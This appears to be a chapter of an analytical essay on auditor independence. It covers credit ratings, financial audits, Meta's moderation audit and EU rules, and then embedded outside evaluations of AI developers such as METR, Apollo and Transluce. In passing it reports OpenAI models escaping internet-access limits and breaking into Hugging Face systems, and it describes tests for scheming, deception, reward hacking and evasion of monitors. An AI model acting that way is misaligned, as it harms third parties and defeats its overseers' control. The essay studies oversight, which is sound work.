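Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays, though without randomization. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

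*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change.

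S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the borrower, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the borrower was weaker and needed a higher rating. In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. This distortion was much smaller than the one in Gujarat.

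A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. The proposed explanation is that borrowers share more information with an agency they have a contract with. On this view, S&P raised its ratings because it had learned things investors didn't know.

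Both explanations fit some of the evidence. Private information probably matters most for weak borrowers, so the larger rise in their ratings could come from better information or from S&P's wish to please them. The link between ratings and expected fees is harder to explain by information alone. S&P may also have become better informed and more lenient at once. Researchers could at least look for an answer by checking which bonds defaulted and which were repaid.

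Having someone other than the rated company pay doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds can benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a good rating. The paper is a draft and covers a single agency, but it suggests that investors can want flattering ratings as much as borrowers do.

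### How an honest auditor can be biased

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, think that conscious corruption, such as recording readings that were never taken, is the exception among professionals. They conclude from a review of psychological research that most auditors who favour a client believe they are being fair.

People who want to reach a particular conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine other evidence more critically, usually without noticing. The staff of the invented chatbot company did this when they reread only the answers that a judge had flagged. Financial auditors face a further problem because they mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has already prepared. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people readily accepted biased proposals from others that they would have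 hesitated to make themselves.

An auditor's small concessions can also lead to larger ones. In their example, an auditor lets a questionable accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor is helping the client hide what both of them have done.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on whether the client's identity affects professional auditors' judgments. In it, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told that the company under review had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential investor in it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

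The difference is modest, with a p-value of 0.037, so it needs support from other studies. But the experiment gave the auditors little reason to be biased, because the client was imaginary and they didn't have to defend their decisions to it. They also had reason to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias". Auditors who worked out their own answer before seeing the company's version were no stricter than those who saw the company's version first, which counts against the earlier theory about proposals.

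A second experiment tested the effect of pay. Half of its 112 volunteers advised the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Afterwards, they privately estimated what the company was worth, and earned extra money if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers said $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, which shows that a fixed fee isn't enough to make people neutral once they feel they are on somebody's side. The way advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates, but with only about nine advisers for each combination of side and payment, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

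This may be one reason the Gujarat reform worked as well as it did. The reform changed who paid the auditors, and it also assigned them to plants at random, which gave them less reason to think of a plant as their client.

### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

There is a serious argument that auditors police themselves. An auditor's signature is worth money only while people trust it, and a firm that approves false accounts can lose other clients and face lawsuits. A large firm with thousands of clients would be foolish to take those risks to please one of them.

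In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors become less independent when they sell consulting and other services to the companies they audit. By 1999, these services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. The researchers measured independence by how readily auditors issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive. No client wants that warning, so if the extra fees buy leniency, the companies that pay the most in such fees should get fewer warnings.

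They found no such link with consulting fees, audit fees or the total. They concluded that auditors' fear of being sued or losing their reputation probably outweighs the benefit of pleasing a client. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link with consulting fees among manufacturers in financial trouble, but those with higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning.

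These findings count against the simple idea that more money means more bias. But going-concern opinions may be a poor place to look for that bias. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies like these found no effect because their measures were too weak to detect one. If an auditor stays silent about a company that fails a few months later, people will ask why. An auditor who accepts a generous estimate of a brand's value runs much less risk, so concern for reputation could be a strong check on bias in the first decision and a weak one in the second.

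The studies also compare clients that pay their auditors more with clients that pay less. All of these clients hired their own auditors, so the studies can't show what would happen if someone else did the hiring.

Moore and colleagues respond to the reputation argument that a lawsuit is distant and uncertain, while the client is there every day. Losing one client may matter little to an accounting firm but a great deal to the partner in charge of that account. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. Andersen later lost its reputation and its business, but too late to protect anyone who had relied on the accounts.

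In a reply to the 2006 article, Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. The later Gujarat trial supports them for one market, though not necessarily for accounting. It involved a few dozen small audit firms, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more where a few large firms dominate. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, though this evidently wasn't enough to stop the false reports.

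### What EY checked at Meta

Content moderation is the closest case to AI testing, because a social network also writes the rules, labels the content and publishes the score. In August 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside auditors to bid for an audit of its content moderation figures. Sarang (2020), a program manager at the company, wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, "No company should grade its own homework." Meta chose EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY spent about six months on the official testing.

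EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). It covers figures for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence, the number of posts Meta acted on, and how many it later restored. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects" and that Meta's internal controls were suitably designed. The table separates the questions behind a figure such as the prevalence of hate speech.

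| Question | Who decided | Did EY give an opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as hate speech? | Meta | No |
| Does a sampled post break the rule? | Reviewers trained on Meta's guidelines | No |
| How should prevalence be defined and calculated? | Meta | It used Meta's criteria |
| Did Meta calculate the figure correctly from its labels? | Meta | Yes |
| Do Meta's controls over this process work? | Meta | Yes |

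EY states that it gives no "form of assurance" over Meta's policies, or over how Meta identifies and labels content that breaks them. It judged the controls against a general framework that companies also use for their financial reporting. Meta (2022) lists the controls that EY assessed, which cover governance, data collection, the movement and totaling of data, reporting, and the software involved, but not whether the rule on hate speech was a good one.

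In that quarter, hate speech made up between 0.02% and 0.03% of views on Facebook. At least two people labeled each sampled post, and a third person decided when they disagreed. If these reviewers had passed half of the posts that broke the rule, the true prevalence would have been about twice as high as reported. EY could still have given the same opinion, because Meta would have counted the labels correctly. EY's opinion also covers the number of posts that Facebook restored after removing them for bullying (363,900 in the quarter), but not whether Facebook was right to remove or restore them.

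EY warns that the "selection of different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements". Such differences can be large when a model is under attack, as they were among the eight judges that scored the same answers from Llama-3.

Lack of access doesn't explain the narrow scope. Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, says that Meta gave EY all the data and documents it needed, and access to dozens of employees. Accountants are good at checking calculations, and EY's opinion gives people less reason to suspect Meta of inventing its figures or discarding inconvenient data. But EY was still only checking the calculations in Meta's assessment of itself.

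Before EY was involved, Meta had also brought in experts in statistics, law and other fields to review the figures. They assessed how useful the measures were, which went beyond EY's question. Sarang says they broadly approved of Meta's choice of measures and recommended adding data on appeals.

Some critics wanted to know about the results of enforcement. The shareholder group As You Sow backed a resolution for Meta's annual meeting in May 2023, a year after EY's opinion. As You Sow's *Enforcement of Community Standards and User Content* (2023) asks the board to explain why enforcement had been ineffective against hate speech, disinformation and incitement, and suggests an assessment by independent outside experts. An advocacy group would be expected to say that enforcement had failed, so its claim isn't evidence of failure. But EY's opinion couldn't have settled the argument, because a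 company can enforce its rules badly even if its counts are accurate.

EY also notes that Meta updates its policies and methods from time to time, and that any effect of these updates shows up in the figures for that period. An auditor doing the same job after Meta narrowed its rule on hate speech in 2025 could therefore have given the same opinion as EY.

### Audits required by EU law

EY's assessment was voluntary. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

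Under the law, an auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, so the auditor has an incentive to keep it as a client. Gujarat also limited firms to three years auditing the same plant, and that did not stop the false reports.

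The auditor's question is broader than EY's was at Meta, because it is whether the platform has obeyed a law that the platform didn't write. But the law often refers back to the platform's own rules. Article 14 requires a platform to enforce its terms of use diligently, objectively and proportionately. EU and national laws define illegal content, but the platform defines the legal content it bans, such as many insults. An auditor can therefore find that a platform enforced its rule on insults properly without considering whether the rule is too narrow.

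The largest platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks such as harm to public debate. The law gives no figure for an auditor to check a measurement against. The European Commission's detailed audit rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor sets the audit criteria, but can see the platform's benchmarks when doing so. If Moore and colleagues are right about how people treat other people's proposals, many auditors will choose criteria close to those benchmarks.

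Google (2024) published EY's first audit of YouTube under the law. Before giving any verdict, the report separates out provisions that aren't obligations an auditor can test, those that don't apply until the Commission acts, and those that depend on conditions that hadn't arisen. This is reasonable for a new law, but it means readers have to check what an opinion covers before relying on it.

The Commission can also investigate a platform whatever its auditor concluded, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This gives a platform a reason to care about whether it actually complies as well as what its auditor concludes, much as the threat of losing electricity did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat.

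### What carries over to AI testing

An AI developer that hires an outside tester is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant that chose its own auditor. It can pick a firm with a reputation for being reasonable, and the firm knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Some Gujarat auditors worked under both systems and did better work when someone else assigned it, which is a good reason not to rely on a tester's character.

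Rechecking should carry over too. A second evaluator could rescore a random fifth of the answers, without the first knowing which ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several other protections: standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways of paying, such as pooled funding. It also recommends that auditors be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of just validating the company's, which goes beyond what EY did at Meta. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, so they have a conflict of interest too.

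If borrowers really do tell more to a rating agency they pay, as the bond studies suggest, a developer might tell less to an evaluator that somebody else has chosen. A pollution auditor needs to reach the wastewater outlet and the chimney, but someone testing a model's safeguards may need the developer to tell them which filters are switched on and what happens after a filter flags an answer. A law could require developers to share this information, but a developer can comply slowly and grudgingly.

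Deciding what to compare is harder in a recheck of harm labels than in a recheck of pollution readings. Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, in units that everyone accepted, so a large gap in one direction was evidence that the auditor was wrong. Two honest people may disagree about harm in text, as the parents in *CAREBench* did. A consistent lean in one direction doesn't prove bias either. GPT-5.4-nano was far stricter than Claude Sonnet 5 on the same medical answers, and no client relationship could explain the difference.

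The accuracy bonus used in Gujarat would be risky under these conditions. It would pay evaluators for agreeing with whoever rechecked their work, so if the rechecker shared the developer's idea of harm, the bonus would reward evaluators for sharing it too. Rechecking against a detailed written rule with agreed examples would reduce this problem, but someone would have to write that rule first.

Pollution also has a legal limit, so a reading of 200 milligrams of particulates was a violation no matter who took it. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off. Attack success rates have no comparable limit. A randomly assigned evaluator, paid from a pool, could test the invented company's chatbot and honestly report 6% under one fraud policy or 13% under the other, and neither figure would be a violation.

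## How independent are today's outside evaluations of AI developers?

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors under the old system. Lawmakers are beginning to require outside evaluations, but they still let developers choose who does them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites SB 315 in Illinois, which makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it. Companies' own safety policies are looser, with Anthropic's providing for outside tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

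The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by several leading developers, sees outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety work. Internal teams know their systems better, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. The Forum says outsiders help most when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, when a safeguard is new, or when a test needs knowledge the company lacks, as in classified fields.

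When an outside evaluation is a service to the developer, the developer can reasonably choose the question and keep the answer private. But someone reading a system card wants an outsider to give them a reason to believe the company's figures. An evaluator who checks the developer's claims for the public needs some control over which questions are asked and whether the answers are published.

### Moving evaluators into the building

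Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked by sending requests to an unreleased model, with the developer's permission, and studying its answers. This lets them try jailbreaks, but it tells them little about how the company's staff use a model before release or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved.

During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

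In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment of an AI developer to March 2026. For it, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

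In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) reports that the company has started to give a METR team this kind of access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its evaluators as METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

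### What the contracts allow

The table compares three of these engagements. Two are pilots at OpenAI that have barely begun, and their terms come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR finished the third, at Anthropic, in October and described its terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

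| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior? | Do models subvert their developer's control, and would anyone notice? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Size | Six weeks | Six people for four months | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Access | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training records and staff | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
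| What the developer may ask to remove | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Any non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about its limits | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

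OpenAI outlined the questions before it announced the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for assessing them. Apollo's assignment covers four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not give them a reason to subvert control, that strong tests do not provoke them into doing so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

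Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is a good one to test, since a single attempt would refute it. But someone has to decide what counts as an attempt, and the answer is as open to argument as the definition of a jailbreak. This approach also gives evaluators no reason to investigate subjects about which the developer makes no claims.

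METR plans to look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI picked the run, and METR will decide what to search for. OpenAI's choice isn't suspicious, since the largest run is an obvious place to start, but METR will learn little about other runs from it.

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests measure what they are meant to measure, a kind of question that EY's opinion on Meta's figures left out. The tests it will examine are for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the refusal rate it reports for Astra on cyber jailbreaks seems to be outside their scope.

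### Who gets in, and what they can see

OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would check outsiders before showing them its unreleased models, but the same check could also keep out a well-known critic. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used it that way.

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI and its foundation. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer grant every request from evaluators unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and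 that it tell them the reason.

Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This may matter more than the right of appeal, because a public refusal exposes the company to criticism even if nobody overturns it.

Access to staff is also restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI responded that evaluators can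 ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, since engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run. It also means that Apollo can publish an employee's account of a problem that left no record only if OpenAI agrees.

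All of this falls short of the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, replied to critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true, because an outsider can have access to a very sensitive model without knowing what worries the people who work on it.

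Anthropic uses the term "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models during its assessment. Few employees have unrestricted access either. The term means little without specifying which employees the evaluator should resemble. Charnock and colleagues suggest the staff who do similar risk assessments, or senior researchers on alignment, the field concerned with making models act as their developers intend.

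### Who pays, and what reaches the public

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR took no payment from Anthropic either, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Neither arrangement therefore includes the client fee that made Gujarat's auditors so obliging, but OpenAI and Anthropic can still choose a different evaluator next time. The Gujarat reform removed that freedom as well as the client fee.

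Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the text before release and may request redactions, and Transluce may tell readers if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Internal models caused the Hugging Face incident, which did much to start the program. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model but catch it in a released one, the public will read only about the released one. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report.

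OpenAI's September principles also give the company time to fix what evaluators find before the evaluators publish. Software companies get the same delay, which is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use. It is less obviously needed when evaluators find that a company's test was badly designed.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work, so OpenAI was only partly right when it told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. Every contract is different, and someone who reads a single report can't know whether a clause in it is normal or a concession that other evaluators would have refused. If evaluators all describe their conditions against one standard, readers can see the differences. But a developer doesn't have to offer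 the minimum, and an evaluator that discloses poor conditions still has to work under them. The proposed levels of assurance for AI audits are a separate attempt to set out what readers should conclude from a given level of access.

### Apollo's complaint about OpenAI

Within three weeks of the announcement of Apollo's pilot, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing its scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of Apollo's work. Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during talks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports both statements.

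Meinke and Chen may not disagree much about the facts, since Meinke is talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access. OpenAI had announced an assessment in two stages. For the first, it promised "selected" public and unreleased models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), along with relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers to explain them. A company could give access to one part of one model's training and say that this was what it had selected. It could also intend to add more later, which seems to be Chen's position.

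Apollo can't do much with access that narrow, whatever OpenAI intended. Records from part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but almost nothing about how models behaved during internal use, the subject of one of the four claims Apollo is there to assess. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims in Apollo's assignment and was less than OpenAI had announced, which in turn was less than Altman had promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

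Apollo may have signed because refusing would have meant seeing nothing, while accepting poor terms left some hope of improving them from inside. It had also secured the right, which it calls essential, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Meinke's complaint looks like an early use of that right. Most disputes between auditors and their clients stay private unless the auditor resigns or the client collapses.

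As of early December, the talks were continuing. If OpenAI widens Apollo's access, the dispute will have shown that publicity gives an evaluator some leverage. If it doesn't, Apollo can publish a report made up largely of questions it couldn't answer, which would embarrass OpenAI but add little to what anyone knows about the models.

### METR contradicts Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic went further and ended with METR publicly disagreeing with the company. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report assessing the dangers of its own models. One section covered AI that speeds up AI research, which worries many people because each generation of models could help build the next one faster than humans can check it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

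METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

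Anthropic's sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below 2, and nobody without the private version could have noticed the difference. Developers have the same kind of discretion when they choose between two definitions of fraud or two judges.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

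METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

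AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's underlying estimate is less certain than that, and relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' general ability. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

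When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while research often has no clear answer.

METR published a range, from 1.4 to 2.9, which lets readers see how much the result depended on its choices. An evaluator could have led with 1.4 to please Anthropic or with 2.9 to get attention. Developers rarely show how much an attack success rate depends on their choice of judge or cutoff.

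### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

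Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would want to know how a leading developer doubled its pace. The company also let METR publish a conclusion that made Anthropic's August report look bad, so it probably wasn't using the redactions to protect its image. Still, the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently. Nobody outside can repeat this evaluation, and Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

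METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show that an outside evaluator can disagree with a developer without deep access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could find these faults by reading the argument carefully, but it could not have found the gap between Anthropic's public and private wording that way.

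Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older METR agreement, whose terms have since changed. That agreement let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and after the company's comments METR changed only minor wording and some methodology, not its conclusions.

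A company's veto over publication makes outside reviews less trustworthy even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked a harsh review, the public might never have heard of it, so the reviews published under such terms could be only the ones the company was willing to tolerate. METR's November terms are better in this respect because they allowed METR to disclose any redactions.

Anthropic removed a great deal under the looser agreement and nothing under the stricter one, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the internal version of the risk report and had few secrets to reveal. A developer will want to redact more when an evaluator sees more, so a report without redactions may just mean that its writers didn't see much.

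### What developers do with the findings

Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Casper and colleagues (2026) examined 449 reports containing 1,120 findings. They classed 179 of the findings as significant and found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those (86%).

The count covers only public responses, and a company may well fix a problem without announcing it. If an evaluator finds a way past a monitoring system, for example, the developer has a good reason to close the gap quietly. "Significant" and "proportionate" are also judgments, and a stricter or more lenient reader would have reached different totals, as the judges of jailbreaks did. The figure does mean that for most of the significant findings, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored it. It doesn't prove that developers ignored 154 serious problems.

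Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing each set of findings, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Evaluators would list any recommendations the developer hadn't dealt with. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who stay for only six weeks can find a flaw, but they will have left before anyone can check the repair.

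### What evaluators stand to gain

Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and free tokens from Anthropic are unlikely to be worth much by comparison.

Operational independence is harder to achieve. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an organization that exists to evaluate those models needs the companies to give it access. Transluce and OpenAI's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. They intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its report on the pilot while OpenAI decides how much to show it in the broader assessment.

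Working together for a long time can also make people less critical. Apollo has published several studies with OpenAI, including one that tested OpenAI's training to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. That experience presumably makes Apollo better at its present job. But Moore and colleagues found that auditors judged the same accounts more favorably when they imagined that the company had hired them, and years of joint research probably have a similar effect.

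Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, a comparison Mowshowitz also makes. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that a developer has recently tried to buy is not an ideal judge of that developer. OpenAI at least acknowledges the problem by including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols.

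Evaluators also have reasons to be harsh. Part of METR's new funding is for tracking AI that improves itself, and donors worried about that may be more impressed by an evaluator that detects it than by one that finds nothing. An evaluator also needs a reputation for independence, and contradicting a famous company helps build one. So a critical report isn't necessarily honest. In METR's case, the rest of the evidence is reassuring, since METR published estimates as low as 1.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

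These incentives conflict, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. A lenient report may help an evaluator keep working with a developer for years, while the evaluator's reputation suffers only if someone later discovers what the report missed. That discovery is less likely when most of the evidence is confidential.

### The accord's deadline

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators and have until December 31, 2026 to hire them. OpenAI presents its four pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI said nothing about Altman's stronger promise of September 12 and suspects the company is retreating from it. He still thinks the pilots are worth having, because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and picked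 credible partners.

At the deadline, Transluce will be about four weeks into its six, and Apollo will have most of its four months left, if it and the developer have agreed by then on what it may examine. A company can therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract before its evaluators have found anything, regardless of how much the contract lets them see.

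## Who else could define the harm categories?

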